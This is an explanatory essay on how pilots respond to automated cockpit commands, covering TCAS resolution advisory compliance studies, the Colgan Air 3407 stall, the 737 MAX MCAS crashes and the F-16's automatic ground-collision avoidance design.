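In 2020 EUROCONTROL reported, based on radar recordings, that pilots had followed only 38% of resolution advisories (RAs) and had flown in the opposite direction in response to 34%. IFATCA repeated both figures in its notice. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), edition 2.2 of the study, gives the fullest account.

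The recordings cover more than nine million flight hours over 12 months in the busy airspace of western and central Europe. They contain 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds. The radar messages left out the limits for 144 advisories that only told pilots to avoid certain vertical speeds, so these could not be assessed. The 38% is 391 of the remaining 1,032.

The responses were judged in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the advisory with the required speed. Method B checks whether the vertical speed has changed by then as much as it would have if the pilot had taken 5 seconds to react and the aircraft had then accelerated at 0.25g.

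The difference matters because Method A checks the descent rate after only 8 seconds. A level aircraft told to descend needs 3.1 seconds of acceleration to reach 1,500 feet per minute. Adding the 5 seconds for reacting makes 8.1 seconds, so a pilot who does exactly what ICAO expects has not quite reached the required rate at the check. A tolerance of 300 feet per minute is enough to count this pilot as complying, but not one whose aircraft was already climbing.

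The problem is worse for "level off" advisories. In the cases that Michalski and Drozdowski examined, aircraft were climbing or descending at more than 2,100 feet per minute on average when the advisory came. A pilot climbing at that rate who reacts after 5 seconds and accelerates correctly is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute 8 seconds after the advisory. Method A can count this as flying the opposite way because the aircraft is still climbing.

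| First advisory | Number | Method A: followed | Method A: opposite | Method B: following | Method B: opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 18% | 30% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 6% | 34% | 4% |
| Level off | 759 | 43% | 42% | 63% | under 1% |
| All | 1,029 | 38% | 34% | 55% | 1% |

(The Method B columns combine the study's figures for aircraft that were climbing, level and descending. Its own summary covers only 894 advisories but gives the same totals. Method A's totals include three more advisories, which told pilots to keep their current rate.)

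Method A classified 348 responses as opposite, and 315 of these were to "level off" advisories. Under Method B, only one of the 759 aircraft told to level off had changed its vertical speed in the wrong direction. Most of the others classified as opposite were late, and Method A's share of opposite responses to all advisories fell to 17% at 12 seconds and 11% at 16. This later analysis does not support the explanation in *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) that pilots responding "opposite" to "level off" advisories had increased their vertical speed instead of reducing it.

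The 34% therefore does not mean that a third of pilots defied TCAS. But late responses do not account for the results for climb and descend advisories, because compliance with them stayed at about a third or less at every interval and under both methods. Under Method B, 39% of crews given these advisories responded too weakly and 23% made no measurable change. The radar data may slightly overstate their compliance, since the radar can pick up an advisory a few seconds after the crew hears it.

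*A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) applied a much easier test to 80,955 "climb" and "descend" advisories near large American airports. A crew counted as complying if it reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. Crews did so in only 56% of cases.

### Why pilots do not follow

The radar study did not examine why pilots failed to follow advisories, but EUROCONTROL had asked pilots about this in an anonymous survey that drew 3,800 responses. Of the 1,321 who had received at least one advisory in the past five years and gave details, 194 (15%) recalled one that they could not follow or did not follow precisely. EUROCONTROL estimated from this that pilots do not follow about 11% of advisories. That is far below the radar figures, no doubt partly because a pilot who responds three seconds late would not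 remember it as a refusal.

The most common reason pilots gave for not following an advisory, in 45% of cases, was that they could see the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye. In another 15%, they said the advisory ended before they could respond, and in 11%, that they were close to the ground. Pilots who rely on sight may be looking at the wrong aircraft or misjudging where it is going. In one of EUROCONTROL's cases, the crew of a business jet saw a small Cessna ahead as they came in to land and ignored a "climb" advisory, not noticing that the Cessna was descending too. The two aircraft passed at the same level, 0.2 nautical miles apart. Following the advisory would have separated them vertically by more than 250 feet.

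Visual contact probably doesn't explain much of the noncompliance at high altitude, where aircraft approach each other faster and are harder to see. Above 29,000 feet, crews followed only 4 of 28 "climb" advisories and 7 of 40 "descend" advisories, as measured by Method A.

Some protective advisories are counterintuitive. A Boeing 777 was descending towards an airport when a Cessna Citation climbed towards it from below at 3,300 feet per minute. The 777's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued a "descend" advisory. At that rate the Citation would climb 1,375 feet in 25 seconds and soon be above the 777, so it was safest for the 777 to pass underneath. The 777's captain saw only that the advisory would take him towards the Citation. The crew ignored it and levelled off, and the two aircraft passed 100 to 200 feet apart vertically and half a nautical mile apart horizontally.

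Pilots also often fail to follow advisories that reverse an aircraft's vertical direction. In Londner and Moss's data, crews complied with 29% of advisories to climb while descending or descend while climbing. Many of these advisories came during approaches to parallel runways, where pilots expect to see another aircraft close beside them and a "climb" means abandoning the landing. Excluding parallel approaches, compliance was 47%, compared with about 68% for advisories that did not reverse the aircraft's direction. Reversing takes longer, but 15 seconds is normally enough to do it and reach 400 feet per minute, so reluctance probably explains some of the gap.

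Pilots also learn from experience that most advisories come in harmless encounters. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of US advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet. These nuisance advisories make it easier to doubt the next one. Londner and Moss's simulations of dangerous encounters suggest that pilots are least likely to respond when a response would help most.

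### Training and displays

Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, tested several remedies on airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots flew in busy arrival traffic at Dallas–Fort Worth under a controller's instructions, and the researchers urged them to use their best judgement. On average they complied for 96.6% of the time an advisory was active, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs. Changes to the traffic display made no significant difference, while a training programme improved compliance.

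The survey also points to weak training. Pilots had practised "crossing" advisories, which take an aircraft through the other's altitude as in the 777's case, only about 30% of the time. Pilots who got no warning in training that an advisory was coming were more likely to respond well to a real one. This is only a correlation, since airlines that use unannounced advisories in the simulator may also train better in other ways, but they are easy to add to training.

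### When pilots may decline

Under ICAO's rules, a pilot must follow an advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or terrain take priority over TCAS. Pilots near the aircraft's maximum altitude are not automatically excused from following a "climb" advisory, because they can trade speed for height, but they must stop doing so if a stall warning sounds. A pilot who declines an advisory for any reason must still not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

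ICAO does not accept visual contact as a reason for not following an advisory, but American guidance, as Londner and Moss describe it, lets pilots decline if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused the advisory and can keep safely clear of it. This avoids unnecessary aborted landings at airports with parallel runways, but it relies on pilots making the same identification that the crew of the business jet got wrong. EUROCONTROL classified about 38% of the advisories that pilots reported not following as having a legitimate explanation, such as a false advisory or one too short to act on.

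TCAS also stops issuing resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, where a sudden descent could take the aircraft into the ground. On 29 January 2025, a regional jet landing at Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with an Army helicopter at about 300 feet, killing 67 people. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the jet's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. They received no resolution advisory, so they had no command to follow or refuse.

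A few weeks later, on 1 March, several crews approaching the same airport received TCAS alerts, although the Federal Aviation Administration said no other aircraft was in the area. Some of the crews broke off their landings, which was reasonable given what they knew.

### Letting the autopilot respond

Pilots normally disconnect the autopilot and fly a collision-avoidance advisory by hand. Airbus offers an autopilot mode that flies the advisory instead, which removes the pilot's reaction time and most errors in vertical speed. EUROCONTROL found no other cockpit measure that could limit the harm when pilots fail to follow an advisory. Another autopilot function prevents some nuisance activations by slowing the climb or descent as the aircraft nears its assigned level.

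In automatic mode, the autopilot follows the advisory unless the crew intervenes. This should help with late and weak responses, but it also lets crews override too early, as fighter pilots can with automatic dive recovery. IFATCA tells pilots to keep the autopilot connected but monitor it closely, and IATA and EUROCONTROL tell them to take over if it fails to hold the commanded rate. Pilots therefore still have to judge the autopilot, but only on whether it is flying the advisory correctly.

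In the simulator, automatic response raised the share of runs with full compliance, but Pritchett and Fleming found that it greatly reduced the percentage of time in compliance during crossing climbs. Some pilots may have taken over when they saw their aircraft climbing towards the other one's altitude. If so, automation helped least with the advisories that look most dangerous, and pilots would need to practise watching a crossing manoeuvre as well as flying one.

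### Choosing a command that pilots will obey

Unlike TCAS, ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration funded as its successor, selects advisories from a table computed in advance and carried on the aircraft. Engineers assign probabilities to how the two aircraft may move and penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then works out which advisory has the lowest expected penalty in each situation. Fewer needless alerts should give pilots less reason to doubt the remaining ones. In 2022, IATA and EUROCONTROL still said the system would enter service in the foreseeable future.

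This approach could also allow for disobedience. Londner and Moss point out that a system may choose "descend" because it would be safer if obeyed, even though pilots would be more likely to obey "climb". Suppose, using invented figures, that crews avoid a collision 95% of the time if they obey an advisory to reverse direction, 90% if they obey one to continue in the same direction, and 50% if they ignore either. With Londner and Moss's compliance rates of 47% for reversing and 68% for continuing, crews would avoid a collision in about 71% of such encounters when told to reverse and about 77% when told to continue.

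Those compliance rates come mostly from encounters that were never very dangerous, and crews may behave differently when another aircraft is very close. The rates would also change if airlines trained pilots better or let the autopilot respond. A table built on current rates would then lead the system to command the weaker manoeuvre even though crews would have followed the stronger one.

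## Automatic nose-down commands: Colgan Air 3407 and the Boeing 737 MAX

TCAS normally issues instructions for pilots to carry out, but some automatic systems move the controls directly. On a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, and on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, such a system pushed the nose down at low altitude and the pilots pulled back. The three crashes killed 396 people. The Colgan captain should have let the nose drop. The MAX pilots were right to resist, but pulling on the column could not keep the nose up for long.

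### Why a stalled aircraft must lower its nose

A wing meets the oncoming air at a slight upward angle, called the angle of attack. Increasing this angle adds lift until it reaches a critical value. Beyond that, the air stops flowing smoothly over the wing, lift falls, drag rises, and the aircraft may roll. This is a stall, and it can happen even when the engines are working normally.

To recover, the pilot pushes the control column forward to reduce the angle of attack. The nose drops, the aircraft loses height, and the wing regains lift. Adding power helps but may not be enough by itself, because drag in a stall can exceed the engines' thrust. Pulling back deepens the stall, but it looks safer close to the ground, where the aircraft has little height to lose.

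Pulling up can also start a stall, because the wing has to produce more lift. At a given angle of attack, lift varies with the square of the speed, so a wing that has to produce lift equal to n times the aircraft's weight stalls at √n times its usual stalling speed. At 1.4 times the weight, the stalling speed is about 18% higher.

On many aircraft, a stick shaker vibrates the control column to warn that a stall is near. Some also have a stick pusher, which moves the column forward. The pusher on Colgan's aircraft, a Bombardier Q400, acts only after the wing has stalled.

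### The last 27 seconds of Colgan Air 3407

The fullest account of flight 3407 is *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), by the US accident investigators, the NTSB. On the night of 12 February 2009, the flight from Newark was approaching Buffalo at 2,300 feet, about 1,600 feet above the airport. The captain had cut the power to near idle to slow down, and the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold altitude. For 18 seconds, neither pilot reacted as a red and black marker on the airspeed displays rose towards the aircraft's falling speed.

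The stick shaker started at 131 knots, and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The aircraft was not yet close to stalling. It was 20 to 22 knots above its stalling speed, which was therefore about 110 knots in steady flight. A switch set for icing conditions had triggered the warning at a speed 15 knots higher than usual, and the ice on the wings had hardly affected their performance.

Within a second, the captain pulled the column back. This raised the load on the wing to 1.4 times the aircraft's weight and, by the square-root rule, the stalling speed to about 130 knots. The aircraft was flying at 125 knots, so it stalled.

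| Seconds after the shaker began | Event | Angle of attack | Captain's pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shaker starts, autopilot disconnects | 8° | 37 pounds |
| 7 | Pusher activates | about 18° | 41 pounds |
| 13 | Pusher activates again | about 21° | 90 pounds |
| 23 | Pusher activates a third time | about 22° | 160 pounds |
| 27 | Recording ends | | |

The first officer retracted the flaps without an order, which raised the stalling speed further. The aircraft rolled steeply from side to side and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

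A pilot can overcome the Q400's stick pusher by pulling with 80 pounds of force and then holding with 66, or can switch it off with a button. A Bombardier engineer told the NTSB that the force was large enough to get a pilot's attention but small enough to overcome if the pusher activated by mistake. Flight 3407's captain overrode the pusher when it was working properly.

It is uncertain whether the pusher could still have saved the flight. The Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, *Bombardier DHC-8-400*, describes recovery from the full stall as impossible. The NTSB thought the aircraft might have recovered in time if the captain had let the pusher lower the nose and then responded correctly. It named his reaction to the shaker as the probable cause, and found that fighting the pusher made things worse. His resistance to the pusher was a premature override, but his earlier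 reaction to the shaker was the larger mistake.

### Why the captain pulled

The NTSB attributed the captain's response to startle and confusion. He made none of the standard callouts, never silenced the autopilot's disconnect horn, and did not apply full power. Fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, though the investigators could not tell how much. The NTSB also considered whether he had mistaken the problem for a tail stall, which pilots recover from by pulling back and retracting the flaps. Both pilots had seen a training video about tail stalls, but the aircraft showed none of the symptoms, and the NTSB thought this mistake was unlikely.

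Training is probably a large part of the explanation. Airline pilots practised responding to stall warnings but not recovering from a developed stall. The test standards required them to lose as little height as possible, so they learned to add power and hold the nose up. At the captain's previous airline, the stall-recovery instructions for another turboprop included "DO NOT lower or allow the nose to fall." That advice can work before the wing stalls, but it is dangerous once the wing has stalled.

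Colgan's pilots also knew when the practice stall was coming and flew it by hand from the start, so they had not practiced taking over when the autopilot suddenly disconnected and the stick shaker activated. Some had never felt the stick pusher. One of the airline's check pilots estimated that about 75% of the pilots who experienced it in the simulator tried to override it. This informal estimate suggests that other pilots might have reacted as the captain did.

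A month after the accident, the same icing switch caused an early stick shaker warning for another Colgan crew approaching Burlington, Vermont. That captain pushed the control column forward, applied full power and landed safely. She had the same company training, so the training cannot have made the mistake inevitable. But she was already flying by hand in clear weather, so she could see outside and wasn't surprised by the autopilot disconnecting.

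Other crews had pulled back against a stick pusher or into a stall before the Colgan crash, and less than four months after it the crew of Air France 447 held their aircraft in a stall. The NTSB asked for pilots to practise unexpected full stalls, including ones in which the autopilot disconnects, and to experience the pusher in a simulator. It also asked for simulators that reproduce how an aircraft behaves once it has stalled, because an unrealistic simulator could teach pilots the wrong response.

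Colgan introduced pusher training after the accident. In 2012 the FAA advised airlines to teach pilots to reduce the angle of attack first, rather than to minimise the loss of height. In 2013 it required airline pilots to practise recovering from full stalls and pusher activations, and gave airlines until March 2019 to comply. The new training corrects the pilots' earlier priority of minimising height loss, which is more useful than telling them to trust the pusher. A pusher can also activate wrongly, and a pilot who understands stalls has some way of judging whether it has.

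### How MCAS moved the tail

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was new on the 737 MAX. Creedy (2019) reports in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* that Boeing designed it to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose was too high. It operated only with the flaps up and the autopilot off.

MCAS moved the stabilizer, the large horizontal surface of the tail. Pilots normally adjust, or trim, the stabilizer with electric switches so that they do not have to keep pulling or pushing on the column. The column moves the elevator, a smaller surface hinged to the back of the stabilizer. If the stabilizer moves far enough nose-down, even raising the elevator fully may not keep the nose up.

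On each flight, MCAS used the angle-of-attack sensor on only one side of the nose. If the reading was too high, MCAS trimmed nose-down for up to about ten seconds. A pilot could stop it by trimming nose-up, but if the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch, MCAS started again. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that feature for MCAS because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back.

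Boeing first limited each MCAS activation to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*, a press story, quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that Boeing did not update its safety assessment for the FAA in time. Even the smaller limit would not have capped the total movement, because MCAS could activate again after each correction.

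### Lion Air 610 and the flight before it

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The replacement read 21° too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker vibrated throughout and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew stopped the nose-down movements by using two switches to cut electrical power to the stabilizer trim, and landed safely.

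The aircraft left Jakarta the next morning as flight 610 with the same fault and crashed into the sea about 11 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. Fortune (2018) quotes Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator, who wanted to know why one crew coped and the next did not. The earlier crew had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit who could watch the controls while the other two worked, and they noticed the trim moving by itself. But they did not mention the shaker or the cutout switches in their report after landing, so the next crew and the mechanics did not learn what had happened or what had worked.

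The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, reconstructs flight 610 second by second. The captain's stick shaker started as the nosewheel left the runway at 6:20 a.m. The crew then received warnings that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. At 6:22:33 they finished retracting the flaps, and the automatic trim ran nose-down for about ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again. Extending them disabled MCAS, but the crew had no way of knowing this because their manuals did not mention the system.

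At 6:25 they retracted the flaps again, and MCAS resumed, activating 21 times over the next five and a half minutes. The captain trimmed back every time. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading out the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which had taken him more than a minute to find, and answering a controller who kept giving them new headings. The captain also called for an engineer on board to come and look. At 6:30:48 he asked the first officer to take control. KNKT's account of the handover doesn't mention him explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed.

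| Activation begins | MCAS trims nose-down | First officer trims nose-up | Lowest recorded trim (units) | First officer's pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 | |
| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 | 65 pounds |
| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds |
| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds |

During the captain's 21 corrections, the recorded trim had stayed between about 4.5 and 6.3 units, where a lower number means more nose-down. The first officer trimmed nose-up for 10 seconds while MCAS trimmed nose-down for 23, and he tried to make up the difference by pulling back on the control column. He twice told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was arranging a block of altitude with the controller, answered that it was OK. The recording ended about 20 seconds later.

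The captain had kept the aircraft flying by repeatedly overriding MCAS, but he never turned it off. The first officer stopped the overrides, the only thing that had worked, probably because he did not know how important they were.

### Why the cutout switches were not enough

Boeing expected pilots to treat unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabilizer, for which they had memorised a procedure that ended with using the cutout switches. But a runaway suggests a stabilizer that keeps moving, whereas MCAS stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switch and could start again after five seconds. Other automatic functions also move a 737's trim in normal flight, so a turning trim wheel was not alarming by itself.

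The other warnings drew the crew's attention elsewhere. One false sensor reading had set off the stick shaker, disrupted the speed and altitude displays and activated MCAS, so the crew faced several alarms that seemed to have different causes. KNKT concluded that the alarms, the repeated MCAS activations and the radio traffic all made the aircraft harder to control. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed to the common cause, but it did not work on this aircraft.

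Ethiopian Airlines 302 showed that finding the switches might not be enough either. It took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, four months after Boeing sent airlines instructions for dealing with the fault. It crashed six minutes later, killing all 157 people on board. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the left angle-of-attack reading was false and MCAS activated four times.

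After the second activation the pilots used the cutout switches, so the third activation had no effect. But the stabilizer was still far nose-down, and on the MAX the switches also cut off the pilots' own electric trim. The pilots could now move the stabilizer only by turning a wheel in the cockpit connected to it by cables. The first officer tried to turn the wheel and said it was not working.

The force of the air on the tail rises with the square of the speed. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft had passed its speed limit of 340 knots. At 340 knots, the force is about 1.85 times the force at 250 knots. Pulling the column back also adds to the load on the screw that the wheel turns. Manuals for older 737s described a technique in which the crew relaxes the pull, turns the wheel while the load is lower, then pulls again. The aircraft loses height each time, and a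 crew already struggling to raise the nose would find it hard to stop pulling.

The pilots appear to have turned the electric trim back on. They trimmed nose-up twice, very briefly, and MCAS activated for the fourth time about five seconds later. According to SKYbrary, opposing it became increasingly difficult and finally impossible. Boeing's instructions had mentioned that pilots could relieve the column force with electric trim before using the cutout switches. The order mattered because once the switches cut off electric trim, pilots could trim only with the heavy manual wheel.

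### Seconds assumed and seconds taken

Aviation regulators require more protection against failures with worse consequences, and engineers rate those consequences partly by how they expect the crew to respond. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which allows about one failure in 100,000 flight hours. The limit for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it, so a system that relied on one sensor could not have met that standard.

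The rating was based on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the unwanted movement. A US House of Representatives committee that investigated the MAX reported in 2020 that federal guidance was based on pilots responding within four seconds. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

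On Lion Air 610, the captain began trimming nose-up about 11 seconds after the first MCAS activation started, nearly three times as long as the guidance assumed. But over the next 21 activations, he stopped MCAS after about four and a half seconds on average, according to KNKT's timings. The aircraft crashed even though he had repeatedly responded about as quickly as the guidance assumed, with the stick shaker running.

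Countering each activation faster with the trim switch would therefore not have solved the problem. The crew also had to recognize that the activations came from a single fault and decide to disconnect the trim, and a reaction time measured on one activation does not include the time this takes. In September 2019 the NTSB issued seven safety recommendations on the MAX after finding that Boeing's simulator tests of unwanted MCAS activation did not include the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Pilots in those tests had only the trim to deal with, so even their initial response times were likely shorter than they would be in a real failure.

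### What the investigators disagreed about

The investigating bodies agree that MCAS was badly designed. KNKT judged its design and certification inadequate and, according to The Independent, thought the system needed redundancy and a fail-safe design. KNKT also criticised the airline's maintenance and the crew. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that KNKT listed nine contributing factors, without which the accident would not have happened.

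The dispute is mainly about Ethiopian 302. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau gave the probable cause as repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS and called the activation unrecoverable, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB (2022) published its objections on its own website after the Ethiopian bureau left them out of the final report. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports the NTSB's position that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures that existed at the time.

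AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* adds that the NTSB wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and their management of thrust. French investigators also criticised the Ethiopian report, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). Neither the NTSB nor the French investigators denied that Boeing was responsible for the faulty system.

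The agencies also disagreed about what caused the false reading. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault, while the NTSB found that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. The cause matters for maintenance but makes little difference in judging the pilots, who faced the same readings either way.

The NTSB is probably right that the aircraft was recoverable early on. The previous Lion Air crew survived the same kind of fault, and the Ethiopian pilots could have reduced thrust and trimmed the nose back up before using the cutout switches. But that doesn't show how many crews would have recovered. Aviation Week notes that regulators had required airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but had not required formal training. The pilots used the cutout switches, which was the main step in the instructions, but got the trimming before it wrong. An override is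 weak protection if it works only when people under that much pressure carry out its steps in the right order, even if the steps are correct.

Ethiopia's government owned the airline, and US regulators had certified the American-built aircraft, so each side had some reason to favour its own account. The French criticism adds weight to the American account of the crew's actions, but MCAS was still the cause of the emergency.

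### The redesign and the limits of force

In its 2019 statement on the Lion Air report, Boeing described three changes to MCAS. It would turn on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never move the stabilizer further than a pilot could counteract with the column. The FAA approved the MAX's return in November 2020, with MCAS inhibited if the sensors differed by more than 5.5 degrees. The agency also required pilots to train for the fault in a simulator.

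The two sensors on Lion Air 610 differed by 21 degrees, so the first change, comparing the sensors, would have prevented that accident by itself. The sensors on Ethiopian 302 differed by far more. The other two changes cover cases that the comparison would miss, such as both sensors being wrong in the same direction. Comparing two sensors also cannot show which one is right, so MCAS does not activate when they disagree. This is acceptable because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. Staying inactive would be harder to justify for a system that had to act to save the aircraft.

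Limited authority also lets a pilot override a correct command, as the Colgan captain did by pulling with 160 pounds of force against the pusher. The Lion Air first officer pulled with 93 pounds against mistaken commands from MCAS, and Fortune reports a pull of as much as 100. A pusher strong enough to defeat the Colgan captain would have been far too strong for the Lion Air pilot if it had activated by mistake. How hard pilots pull reflects how frightened or determined they are, and is a poor guide to whether they are right.

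Designers can partly reduce this problem by making false activations rarer, as Boeing's sensor comparison does, and by limiting the total movement so that pilots can resist a faulty system and keep flying. But pilots may also resist the system when it is correct, and crash. No level of force prevents both kinds of crash, so some of the protection has to come from what pilots know about stalls.

### How a pilot could have told them apart

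The shaker felt much the same in both aircraft, and in both the nose went down when the pilot wanted it up. The instruments and controls gave better evidence:

| | Colgan 3407 | Lion Air 610 |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 131 knots and falling, with the digits turning red | More than 300 knots on both sides less than three minutes after lift-off |
| Agreement between the two sides | No disagreement warnings | Warnings that speed and altitude disagreed |
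| Nose and flight path | Nose 9° up, level, power near idle | With the shaker running, nose 3° up and climbing at 1,500 feet a minute |
| What moved | The column, forward | The trim wheel, again and again after each correction |
| What the pilot needed to do | Let the nose drop and add power | Trim nose-up, then cut off the trim |

An airliner climbing steadily at more than 300 knots with its nose slightly up is not stalled. When the Lion Air first officer asked for their speed, the controller reported 322 knots over the ground, which gave some independent support to both airspeed displays. The displays differed by about a dozen knots, but even the lower reading was far above any plausible stalling speed. At about the same moment, an automatic voice in the cockpit warned that the airspeed was low. That warning added little evidence of a stall, because it depended on the same bad sensor as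 the shaker.

The Colgan captain had less time. About seven seconds passed between the stick shaker and the stick pusher's first activation, although the falling speed had been on display for 18 seconds before the shaker. At night, in poor visibility and with the autopilot disconnected, he could not have worked through a checklist. He needed to know already that he should lower the nose when the aircraft was slow and its nose was high.

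Pushing forward every time the shaker activates would not be a safe rule either. On Lion Air 610 the shaker began at lift-off, when a strong push could have put the aircraft back on the runway or into the ground beyond it. 737 pilots memorise combinations of nose angle and engine power that keep the aircraft flying safely when airspeed readings are unreliable, for instance 4° up and 75% fan speed with the flaps retracted. These settings do not depend on the angle-of-attack sensor. The Lion Air captain asked for the memorised steps about a minute after take-off, but the first officer did not respond.

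Holding those settings would have kept the wing from stalling while the crew looked for the fault, but only if the pilot also kept trimming against MCAS. The best clue to the fault was the trim wheel beside the pilots' knees. It turned nose-down without a pilot's command, stopped when the captain pressed his trim switch, and started again five seconds after he let go. A pilot who noticed that pattern could have used the cutout switches without having heard of MCAS, as the previous night's crew had done.

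## Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Colgan captain and the Lion Air first officer both pulled back hard, and the force of the pull could not show which of them was right. Engineers working on the F-16 relied mainly on timing instead. Their Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control only after the point when a pilot aware of the ground would normally have pulled up. A pilot who hasn't pulled up by then is probably unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere.

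The system guards against controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot who doesn't see the danger, or can't avoid it, flies a working aircraft into the ground. In a tight turn, blood drains from the pilot's head and the pilot can pass out. At night, a pilot can mistake a dive for level flight, and a sudden roll and pull-up may then feel like the start of a crash. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such accidents account for 75% of F-16 fatalities.

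Warnings alone had not solved the problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that engineers had already put six warning systems on the F-16. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and the warnings often came so early that conscious pilots ignored them or switched them off.

### Finding the last usable moment

Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe five steps:

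1. The navigation system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. The computer projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby ground, based on where the aircraft is and how it is manoeuvring.
4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If a collision is imminent, the autopilot flies the recovery and returns control as soon as the danger has passed.

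*Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account by a former Air Force flight test engineer who rode in the back seat of a test aircraft in 1998, gives more detail on the second and fifth steps. The computer continuously simulated the recovery it would fly if it had to start immediately, allowing for the fuel burned, the weapons on board and its own processing delays. It used this simulation to calculate how long the aircraft could continue before the recovery would take it below a minimum height.

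When the time ran out, a recorded voice called "Fly-up! Fly-up!" If the aircraft was upside down, the autopilot first pushed the nose towards the sky. The autopilot rolled the aircraft at 180 degrees a second until the wings were level and pulled up at 5g, which makes everything in the cockpit feel five times as heavy. If the aircraft was too slow for 5g, the autopilot pulled as hard as the wing allowed. Once the aircraft pointed above the terrain, the voice said "You got it!" and the pilot had control again.

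The last usable moment depends heavily on the dive. An aircraft that holds a constant speed v and pulls up at n times the force of gravity from a dive at angle γ loses a height of

(v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

before it is level, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. One 1998 test imitated an unconscious pilot diving at 530 knots, about 895 feet a second, with the nose 55° below the horizon. A 5g pull from there takes about 2,500 feet. The aircraft is losing about 730 feet of height a second, so the pull has to begin at least 3.4 seconds before it would hit the ground. In a 10° dive at the same speed, the pull takes about 95 feet and can begin 0.6 seconds before impact. (Both figures leave out the roll and the time the pull takes to build up.)

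A warning based on height cannot suit both dives. At 1,000 feet, the pilot in the shallow dive has more than six seconds left and will find a warning annoying, but the aircraft in the steep dive is already too low for a 5g pull to avoid the ground.

### Why preventing collisions came third

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the designers gave the system three aims, in order of priority: to do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, to avoid impeding the pilot's mission, and to avoid a collision.

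Preventing collisions comes last because F-16 pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that pulled up at the first sign of danger would keep interrupting them. They would switch it off, as they had the warnings. The first aim was also practical, because the recovery is violent. During one demonstration in 1998, it threw a data cartridge heavier than a videotape out of its case and against the canopy.

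In 1997, the American team and the Swedish air force ran flight tests to learn when pilots would consider an automatic recovery too early. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, which helped to identify any who had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Niedober and colleagues report that an automatic recovery was acceptable if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when it could still just miss the ground.

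Engineers call those 1.5 seconds the nuisance budget. Any errors in the map, the aircraft's measured position and the predicted recovery have to fit within it. The budget equals about 1,100 feet of height in the 55° dive but only about 230 feet in the 10° dive, so an error in a hill's mapped height matters much more in the shallow dive.

The recovery also has to be forceful, because a gentle one would need to start too soon. By the formula above, a 3g pull from the 55° dive takes about 4,800 feet and has to begin 6.6 seconds before impact. That is more than three seconds earlier than the 5g pull, and twice the nuisance budget.

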